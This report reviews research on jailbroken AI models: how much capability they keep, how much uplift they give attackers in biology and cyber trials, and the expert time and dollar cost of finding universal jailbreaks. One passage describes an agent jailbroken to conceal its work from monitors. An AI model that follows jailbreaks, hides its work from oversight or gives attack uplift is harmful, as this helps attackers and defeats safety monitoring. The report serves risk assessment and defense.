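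The term "jailbreak tax", meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, comes from *The Jailbreak Tax* by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025). They made models refuse mathematics and biology questions, whose answers are easy to check, and then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. The worst jailbreak cut accuracy on mathematics by 92%, while others barely reduced it. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how large its tax was. In a variant of the experiment, they reworded school mathematics to sound criminal so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse, and jailbreaking it cut accuracy by up to 26%.

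Under most jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters lost similarly large shares of their ability. On this evidence, a developer could expect a jailbreak that made one model's answers worse to do the same to the next model's.

### Stronger Claude models lose less

Anthropic's researchers found the opposite in May 2026. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5, the weakest, to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from the company's bug bounty or from expert red-teamers, including those at the British and American government AI institutes. The rest came from published work.

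The researchers used five multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond covers science, WMDP Bio covers biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons, and the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test cover practical virology. ProtocolQA covers laboratory protocols, and CloningScenarios covers how to plan DNA cloning.

For every combination of model, test and jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question, such as requesting careful reasoning or a critique of a first answer, and kept the best score. This imitates an attacker who experiments. No single way was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and using only one would have understated the retained ability by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. Keeping the best of ten scores can also raise the result through luck, but they did the same for the normal scores.

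The table averages their results over the five tests. The last column is the mean of the five separate losses, so it can differ slightly from a loss calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Normal score | Jailbroken score | Mean relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
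| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

At maximum effort, the model reasons longest before it answers. From the first row to the last, the normal score rose by a factor of 1.37 and the jailbroken score by a factor of 1.87. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort outscored Sonnet 4.5 in normal use on all five tests, so an attacker would have done better with a jailbreak on the newer model than with unrestricted access to the older one.

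Much of the improvement seems to come from stronger models coping better with complicated jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks make a request harder to interpret, and a model that misreads a question is unlikely to answer it correctly. Zhu and colleagues audited transcripts from three of the models and found that correct interpretation correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could interpret several jailbroken requests that Haiku 4.5 could not. The more text a jailbreak added to the request, the more ability the models tended to lose (rank correlation 0.69), so a developer can roughly guess which old jailbreaks will reduce ability most. A few jailbreaks still substantially reduced every model's ability. The strongest attack known at the time reduced ability very little, by about 2% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

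CloningScenarios goes against the trend. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6's normal score on this test rose from 75.8% to 97.0%, while its jailbroken score rose from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax went up from 17% to 25%, even though an attacker would have got better answers. The normal scores are all multiples of 1/33, so the test probably has only 33 questions, each worth about three points. Without this test, the mean loss at maximum effort would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. Someone reviewing an old jailbreak should look at the jailbroken score itself, since the tax can rise even when the jailbroken model has become more capable.

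### Reasoning and longer tasks

Jailbreaks damaged reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each test requires by comparing the models' scores when they answered immediately with their best scores when they reasoned first. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, the jailbreak tax was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. For the three strongest models, ranking the tests by how much reasoning they require gave almost the same order as ranking them by loss, but five tests are too few to establish a rule.

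The researchers suggest that handling a jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a jailbreak that leaves a model's factual knowledge intact may still spoil its help with planning or troubleshooting. But the gap between benchmarks is already small for the strongest configuration, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, which lost 2.3% on WMDP Bio and 5.5% on GPQA Diamond.

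Longer tasks gave a very different result. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues turned a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training into a research agent that searches the web, delegates work to copies of itself and combines the results. They gave it 30 open-ended biology tasks with each of nine jailbreaks. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost 40% of that score on average with one. Losses for individual jailbreaks ranged from under 2% to about 76%.

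The 40% loss was measured on an agent that had to try to hide its work throughout, so it doesn't apply to agents in general. The researchers added this requirement because, when they applied the existing jailbreaks unchanged, the agent interpreted the instruction once and then worked openly. They considered this unrealistic because a monitor would have caught it. Much of the loss probably comes from the requirement, which an attacker could drop where nobody monitors the agent's work. The hiding was also incomplete, and the researchers had adapted the jailbreaks to agents in only one of many possible ways. A determined attacker might find an adaptation that preserves more of the agent's ability.

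Earlier evidence also suggests that jailbroken agents can remain capable. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) used simulated tools to test 15 models from five developers on tasks such as ordering a forged passport. They compared scores on the tasks that jailbroken models didn't refuse with scores on harmless versions of the same tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82% on the harmless ones, and GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, a loss of about 6%. These tasks were fairly easy, the main comparison used a single jailbreak, and the agents didn't have to hide anything. We still don't know from these two experiments how much ability a jailbroken model loses on long, difficult tasks, where a capable agent could do the most harm.

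### Where the measurements may mislead

Multiple-choice scores make jailbreaks look less damaging than they are, because a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right. On GPQA Diamond, a jailbreak that reduced Haiku 4.5 from its normal 64.6% to the 25% expected from guessing would count as a 61% loss, although nothing useful would remain. If we count only the points above 25%, Haiku 4.5 lost 64% of its ability on this test, instead of the 39% given by the usual formula. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort only from 5.5% to about 8%, so guessing cannot explain the trend toward smaller losses in more capable models. With the correction, Opus 4.6 has more than four times the jailbroken ability of Haiku 4.5 on this test, but only 1.7 times the normal ability.

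Choosing from a list is also easier than writing a usable procedure. In five of the ten ways of asking, Zhu and colleagues supplied the answer options in a second message without the jailbreak, which probably helped the models somewhat. They assume that losses of ability on harmless biology questions carry over to the harmful requests the jailbreaks were designed for. This is plausible, since the model has to interpret the same kind of prompt, but nobody can confirm it from harmless questions alone.

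*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes grading open-ended answers for accuracy and substance by comparing them with reference answers. This comes closer to measuring what an attacker needs. The reference answers are hard to get because models tend to refuse to write them, but a developer can generate them with a version of its own model that has no safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues did this when they graded red-teamers' results. They counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a checklist as the unguarded model's answer did, so an answer could lose up to half its detail and still count. A developer that kept the checklist scores as well as the verdicts could directly measure how much ability a jailbroken model loses on dangerous material.

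Outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a jailbroken model keeps. They can run harmless tests through a jailbreak on any public model, but they seldom have an unguarded version for comparison, so Nikolić and colleagues have asked developers to give researchers access to such versions.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models. They expect the trend to hold for other developers' models, but nobody appears to have published the same test on one. Their result differs from the earlier one on Llama, perhaps because the two studies covered different levels of ability and mostly different jailbreaks. On WMDP biology questions, the largest Llama model scored 82.8% normally and Haiku 4.5 scored 82.2%, so on that measure the earlier study's range of ability ends about where the newer one's begins. Zhu and colleagues also did not test the jailbreaks that had reduced Llama's ability the most.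 The tax may start to fall only above a certain level of ability, or it may fall only for some kinds of jailbreak.

Other evidence is indirect. The UK AI Security Institute found that universal jailbreaks gave accuracy close to that of an unguarded model, which suggests that Claude isn't the only model to keep most of its ability when jailbroken. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that when researchers removed the safety training from Qwen and Llama models, how much ability the models lost depended on the method and the model family. Removing safety training is different from prompting, but the finding is a reason not to apply Claude's percentages to another company's model. A comparison across developers is feasible. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions, though it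 measured what a reliable jailbreak costs an attacker, not how much ability the model keeps.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. An average over all of them describes how much ability the models keep under jailbreaks in general, but it may be too high or too low for the few that still work. Results also vary widely between jailbreaks, and an attacker can choose the one that reduces ability least. Someone deciding about a particular jailbreak should test that jailbreak. Testing with single questions also doesn't show what happens over weeks of use, and much of the standard testing has the same gap. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes only attacks that take a single message.

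### How much protection to assume

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks meaningfully reducing a model's ability when they write safety cases for their most capable models. They say risk assessments should not discount the help a jailbroken model could give unless someone has tested that particular model, jailbreak and task. This advice is notable coming from Anthropic, whose 2025 argument for ASL-3 gave less weight to jailbreaks that badly degrade the model's answers. Its researchers had no obvious motive to weaken that argument.

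The cautious alternative is to assume no tax. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this when it simulates a newly released jailbreak. It assumes that once the safeguards stop working, the assistant behaves as it did before the developer added them. In the formula, d = 0 and J = N. For the strongest Claude configuration, this assumption would overstate the jailbroken score by about a tenth on average, an acceptable error given that the developer avoids testing every jailbreak. For a weak model, it could overstate the score by half, and a developer might then spend effort on jailbreaks that produce little of value.

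A developer that wants credit for a larger jailbreak tax should have to demonstrate it on the current model at its highest effort setting, using several ways of asking and tasks close to the feared harm, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. A result from Haiku 4.5 would have been badly out of date for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

The tax on a jailbreak, meaning the ability a model loses under it, matters less when attackers have a better technique. If another jailbreak gives nearly undamaged answers for the same effort, the developer should deal with that one first, because closing the high-tax jailbreak will not protect people much. If the high-tax jailbreak is the only one that works, its tax provides real protection as long as that remains true.

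A developer may have given an earlier model stronger safeguards because of what it could do in normal use. If a new model scores as well through an open jailbreak as that model did without one, the developer has good reason to reconsider leaving the jailbreak open, even if the jailbreak tax is still substantial. The comparison is only a reason for a review, because a test score doesn't show how much the answers would help someone with a harmful aim. Measuring that takes trials with human participants.

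## Measuring how much a jailbroken model helps an attacker

Even a high-scoring jailbroken model that gives expert answers may not help an attacker much. The attacker still has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the plan, and might have managed just as well with a search engine.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a model that Amazon had not yet released, and others had only a search engine. Subject experts rated between 19% (biology) and 69% (chemistry) of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. But the model materially improved only the radiological plans. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically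 significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. Amazon then trained the model against the problems it had found and updated its content filter, and a repeat of the test found no material improvement in the plans.

### How an uplift study works

Researchers first decide whose uplift they want to measure, since a model may help a novice a lot but barely help a specialist. They recruit people with that level of skill and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model and the internet, and the other gets only the comparison tools, usually the internet without AI. Random assignment makes the groups likely to be similar in other ways, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

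Researchers can't ask participants to build a weapon, so they assign a proxy task, such as writing a laboratory protocol, growing cells or breaking into a practice network. Ideally, the graders don't know which participants used the model. If 20% succeed with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. The ratio alone can mislead, because a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both threefold, but the first adds 2 successful attackers per hundred who try and the second adds 40.

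Participants also need a model that will answer their questions. Few know how to jailbreak one, so developers often provide a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed. This version stands in for a jailbroken model, but it overstates how much an attacker would gain from a jailbreak that makes the model's answers worse. It may also still refuse some requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes that the helpful-only version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of biology tasks. In trials that use public models instead, refusals may hide some of the uplift.

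### Planning a biological attack

The first trials found little evidence that language models help attackers. In 2024, the research organisation RAND compared teams that planned a biological attack with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). Gupta and colleagues point out that there were only 15 teams, and the models dated from summer 2023. In a trial the same year, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of its 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which could have been due to chance.

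In 2025, Anthropic ran trials of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The results were more worrying, and they contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that such trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

Anthropic later used harder tasks and better-trained participants. For Mythos Preview, a restricted-access predecessor of Mythos 5, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons experience and gave them 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The table compares this trial with the others. The figures for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 come from Gupta and colleagues' comparison of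 earlier studies.

| Model | People who used it | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | Novices | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 1.70 times the control group's score |
| Opus 4 | Novices | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the control group's score |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 biologists | Virus protocol | 5.6 critical failures on average |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 biologists | Virus protocol | 6.6 critical failures on average |
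| Mythos Preview | 12 biologists | Virus protocol | 4.3 critical failures on average |
| Mythos 5 | 5 mixed teams of three | Plan for a biological catastrophe | No plan free of critical gaps |

The task changed between tests, so the table can't show a steady rise or fall in uplift since Opus 4. Even the three virology results are hard to rank. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because it had three days instead of four to complete the 16 hours, or perhaps by chance. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but nobody produced a working protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The model averaged 4.0 critical failures in five attempts without a person, so the biologists seem to have added little.

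Anthropic's experts also rate uplift directly, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it matches a world-leading specialist. The median for Mythos Preview was 2. Anthropic reports the same median from its biology experts for Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, and those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. One chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a 0, while two others thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. These ratings are opinions about usefulness, collected without a control group, but they give reason not to assume that each release helps attackers more than the last.

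The result that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists, and Anthropic thought this suggested the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the two kinds of team were equally good, the generalists would still take both top places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The model probably narrows the gap, but it's unclear by how much because no team worked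 without it.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities, ran a larger study of novices. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants answered about 5% correctly with only the internet, and over 17% with access to several leading models of mid-2025. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without the models. The share of right answers was about 3.4 times as high with the models.

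On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts using the internet. The models often did better when they worked alone, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, although they were mostly asking test questions rather than requesting a weapon.

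The research organisation Active Site tested whether novices could use such answers at a laboratory bench. Its trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They had goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

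Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. Some results suggested that the models helped. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

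Both studies used models of the same generation, including Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, so the age of the models can't explain why one found a large effect and the other almost none. But the studies tested different kinds of tasks, and laboratory work depends partly on skills that are hard to convey in text, such as keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

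Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the molecular cloning task, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models ordered their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to order the right ones. A year later, Mythos 5.1's testers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

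The results also depend on how the researchers counted success. Every extra right answer raises the score on a written test, but participants in the laboratory trial had to complete all three core tasks, so help with growing cells did not improve the result if they then failed at cloning. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* makes a stronger claim, that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. That may well be true of single procedures, but the Active Site trial gives little evidence that it is true of a whole workflow, at least with 2025 models.

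### Uplift in cyberattacks

A cyberattack requires no laboratory work, so a model's output can do damage more directly. An agent, meaning a model that can run programs and react to the results, can carry out much of the attack itself.

RAND's first results were nevertheless modest. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 novices and technically skilled people to attempt three multi-step practice attacks from start to finish. Half had AI tools, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder two, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Safeguards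 may have limited how much AI helped, because half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of these had to ask again at least three times. A jailbroken model would presumably have helped them more.

After the trial ended in January 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Their prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process hung. This wasn't a randomised trial and the people entering the prompts were not novices, but the size of the change leaves little doubt that a novice who can install the software could now do what almost nobody in the trial had managed.

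The best recent evidence on more experienced people comes from a November 2026 study of penetration testing, in which testers attack a network with its owner's permission. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, paired 40 people by experience and gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They chose this model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised work with refusals. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network.

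Testers with AI scored 65.95 on average, against 26.75 without, on a scale that gives more points for more serious security flaws. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI scored higher. Testers with AI also got much deeper into the network, with 13 of the 20 finding flaws on its internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 without. The agent working alone scored 76, better than the average person it assisted, but never reached an internal machine. A test of the model alone would therefore have missed the most important uplift, which was helping people reach those machines. However, Yu and colleagues used only one run of the agent alone as their reference, and another might have gone further.

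The most skilled attackers may gain less from AI. The highest score in that study, 158, went to someone without AI, while the best score with it was 135. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest on the training platform Hack The Box, where AI-assisted teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference could be because keener or better-equipped teams chose it. Even a small gain for an expert may do more damage than a large one for a novice, who starts with much less skill.

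### Whether harm grows with capability

How much more harmful a jailbreak becomes as models improve depends on why the attacker couldn't do the task before. These results don't support a simple rule that a model twice as capable makes a jailbreak twice as harmful.

Uplift stays flat as models improve if the attacker lacks only information that is available elsewhere. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, models gave novices no advantage on one task, a virology design problem for which the researchers provided everyone with the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53.4% with the models and 58.2% without them. The researchers suspect this was because the paper spared participants from searching for the method, but they can't be sure, since they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Still, a jailbreak that only gets a model to repeat a published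 document should help an attacker about as little on a strong model as on a weak one.

The help an attacker gets can jump when a new model completes a chain of steps that attackers used to fail at. RAND's harder practice attacks are the clearest example. Few people could finish them in 2025, even with a chatbot and eight hours, but by April 2026 an agent could do them all. This is partly because a modest improvement on each step can turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually works. If an attack needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it works 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. These figures assume that the steps are independent and nobody gets a second try, so real attacks will succeed more often.

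Anthropic's virology trial may show the stage before such a jump. The average number of critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but there were still no usable protocols. An assessor who counted only usable protocols would miss this change. Counting the remaining failures gives some warning, though the last few may be the hardest to remove, and someone would still have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory.

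A jailbreak that adds little to what an attacker could already do can come to add a lot as models improve. For example, a novice may be able to read the public description of a known software vulnerability but not use it. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on malicious code written by better programmers, whereas Claude Code can now write and run such code on request. Once a jailbroken model can do this for a novice, the public description is no longer a reason to tolerate the jailbreak.

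Uplift can also fall, either because defenders fix the vulnerability or because attackers get the same help elsewhere. Over two weeks, staff at UK AISI used several leading models to search for configuration mistakes in their own cloud platform. They fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A jailbroken model's ability to find that mistake therefore no longer helps an attacker against this platform.

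Uplift can also fall because publicly available tools improve, which is less welcome. In 2025, a jailbreak that got a chatbot to complete RAND's hardest challenges would have given attackers a new capability. By April 2026, publicly available models could complete them with ordinary prompts, so the same jailbreak would have provided no uplift over current tools, even though the world had become more dangerous. Measured uplift therefore depends heavily on whether assessors compare the model with today's tools or with those of a fixed year.

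### Objections to the trials

Most of the trials are too small to rule out effects that would matter. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of their internet group and 40.4% of their model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that models don't help novices. It is more useful for setting an upper limit, since its pooled estimate makes an average effect above about 2.6 times unlikely for those models and tasks. Small studies can still be convincing when the effect is large, as in Yu and colleagues' result of 18 pairs out of 20.

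Proxy tasks are a harder problem because nobody can check them against a real attack. Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate whether a plan would work, but no one carried it out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and nobody was defending RAND's practice systems. These omissions probably make an attack look easier than it is. But a model might also help with the parts the researchers left out, such as buying equipment discreetly, so the tests could either overstate or understate the uplift. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing the individual steps most likely to stop an attacker, as RAND recommends for cyberattacks.

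Participants may also not represent real attackers well. They are mostly students or paid volunteers, who have less reason to persist than an attacker and may be less willing to learn to use the model well. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis. More training might help, although participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

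Few studies include people who already have dangerous expertise. Gupta and colleagues deliberately left out skilled people, and Anthropic's expert panels for Mythos Preview had just over a dozen members. This is a serious gap because Anthropic's chemical testers found that Mythos 5 gave more help to users who knew more. A trial that tests only novices could make a jailbreak look harmless when the person most likely to benefit from it is a trained chemist.

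Records of actual misuse can fill a little of this gap. Anthropic scored people who had used AI for cyber operations by how much risk they posed, and the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of its study period. These were real attackers with their own skills and motives, but only the ones Anthropic knows about, and there is no comparison group to show what they would have managed without the model. The share could also have risen because detection improved.

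### What last year's study says about this year's model

If a trial found substantial uplift, that result is a reasonable minimum for a more capable successor model, unless defenders or public tools have caught up or the new model is worse at the task. A finding of no uplift becomes outdated much faster. When RAND published its cyber trial on 28 May 2026, models available in April could already solve the challenges that its participants had failed to complete.

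UK AISI's measurements suggest how quickly this happens in cybersecurity. The institute estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In a year, the length would almost triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. UK AISI cautions that its curve is not a forecast. It also limits how much text a model may process per task, which makes the results comparable but understates what the newest models can do. No comparable figure exists for uplift in a biology laboratory, where progress may be slower.

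*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) offers a way to update an estimate without a new trial. Its nine risk models break cyberattacks into steps and use judgments from human and AI-simulated experts to convert benchmark scores into changes in the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. This is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for predicting a sudden increase in risk, because the experts have to guess in advance what score a model needs before it can get an attacker past the step where everyone used to fail.

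Developers don't always run new trials either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that the company may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is sensible if a stronger model has already had the same trial. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be less capable than Mythos 5 in biology, so the Mythos 5 results give a cautious estimate for Opus 5, though results from Opus 4 would not.

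Parts of an old study remain useful even when its conclusion about the model is outdated. What people can do with only a search engine, and where they get stuck, probably change slowly. A developer that has left a jailbreak open can use it to give the new model the old task, then compare the result with the original participants' work. RAND's repeat shows that this can cost less than $20. If the new model completes a task that people with the old model could not, the old study no longer supports leaving the jailbreak open. If the new model fails, the answer is less clear, because a person might get it past the obstacle, as 13 of Yu and colleagues' 20 testers did. The developer would then need at least a small trial with people who know how to use the model.

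## Measuring how hard a jailbreak is to find and use

A dangerous answer helps only the attackers who can get it. Suppose one jailbreak takes a specialist several weeks, while another works for anyone who copies it from a web page. The second exposes the public to far more attackers, even if both produce the same answers.

Finding a jailbreak usually takes much more effort than using it. Somebody has already found a tolerated jailbreak, so the important measures are how easily other people could find or copy it and how much work it takes to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model to get meaningful help with a cyberattack. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attack takes far more effort and the model's work gets worse. OpenAI therefore worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about those that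 work for a single task.

The most common measure of effort is expert time, the hours that skilled testers work before they have a universal jailbreak. Testers can also estimate how much money an attacker would spend to reach the same point. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Testers can also count the requests that the safeguards block and the accounts that the developer bans, which may matter most to a real attacker.

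### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it mostly reports how long they took to find. In its comparison of two models' biological safeguards, the time rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies adds that the 10-minute jailbreak was a public one his team already knew. The increase therefore partly reflects the difference between reusing an old attack and finding a new one. It is still real progress, since the known attacks presumably no longer worked on the later model.

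The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends heavily on the type of harm. On one model, Davies and his colleagues needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer therefore can't use the 5-hour figure as evidence that a jailbreak for fraud or harassment is hard to find on the same model.

The table lists the main published times. UK AISI ran all the tests except the one in January 2026, which Anthropic organised.

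| Safeguards tested | Reported | Time spent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed model, biology | December 2025 | 10 minutes | Jailbreak |
| Unnamed model released six months later, biology | December 2025 | Over 7 hours | Jailbreak |
| Anthropic's new classifiers, weapons questions | January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | April 2026 | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
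| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Hours for single exchanges, days for agentic work | Jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber | July 2026 | Often hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

The January result looks out of line with the others. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, though CNAS notes that they still found narrower ones. The 1,700 hours are a total, and one person working full-time for most of a year might learn far more about the system's weaknesses than a hundred people working 17 hours each. The bar for success was also high, since testers had to get detailed answers to all eight test questions, and UK AISI's stronger attack method came only in February. The January result shows that the classifiers resisted those testers and the methods they had, but it is weak evidence of how long a specialist would need now.

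Government testers also get help that attackers don't. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving British and American testers versions of its models with no safeguards, partial safeguards and full safeguards, so they could develop an attack in stages. The testers also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, and documents about known weaknesses. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the system that monitors GPT-5.6 and the exact wording of its policy. An outsider with the same skill would probably need longer. The published hours also leave out the months or years the testers spent developing their methods on earlier models.

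### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, measures effort in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 common building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidates. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

Each candidate jailbreak was first tested on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. Candidates that worked on at least half of a domain's requests were tested on 24 new ones, and those that passed again were tested on the full set of 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain. Three automated graders had to agree that an answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail.

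Of the random candidates, 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 (2%) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $58 and $278 each. The red-teamer's experience raised the share to 77% for Grok (385 of 500 candidates) and 46% for Gemini (231 of 500). Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The averages come from dividing the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, has to check that it works reliably, and gains little from ten near-copies of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time until one proves reliable:

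cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

They adjusted the number of candidates for near-copies. The table gives the resulting estimates.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
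| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

When the random search found nothing, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using the same method would have to spend more than $14,200.
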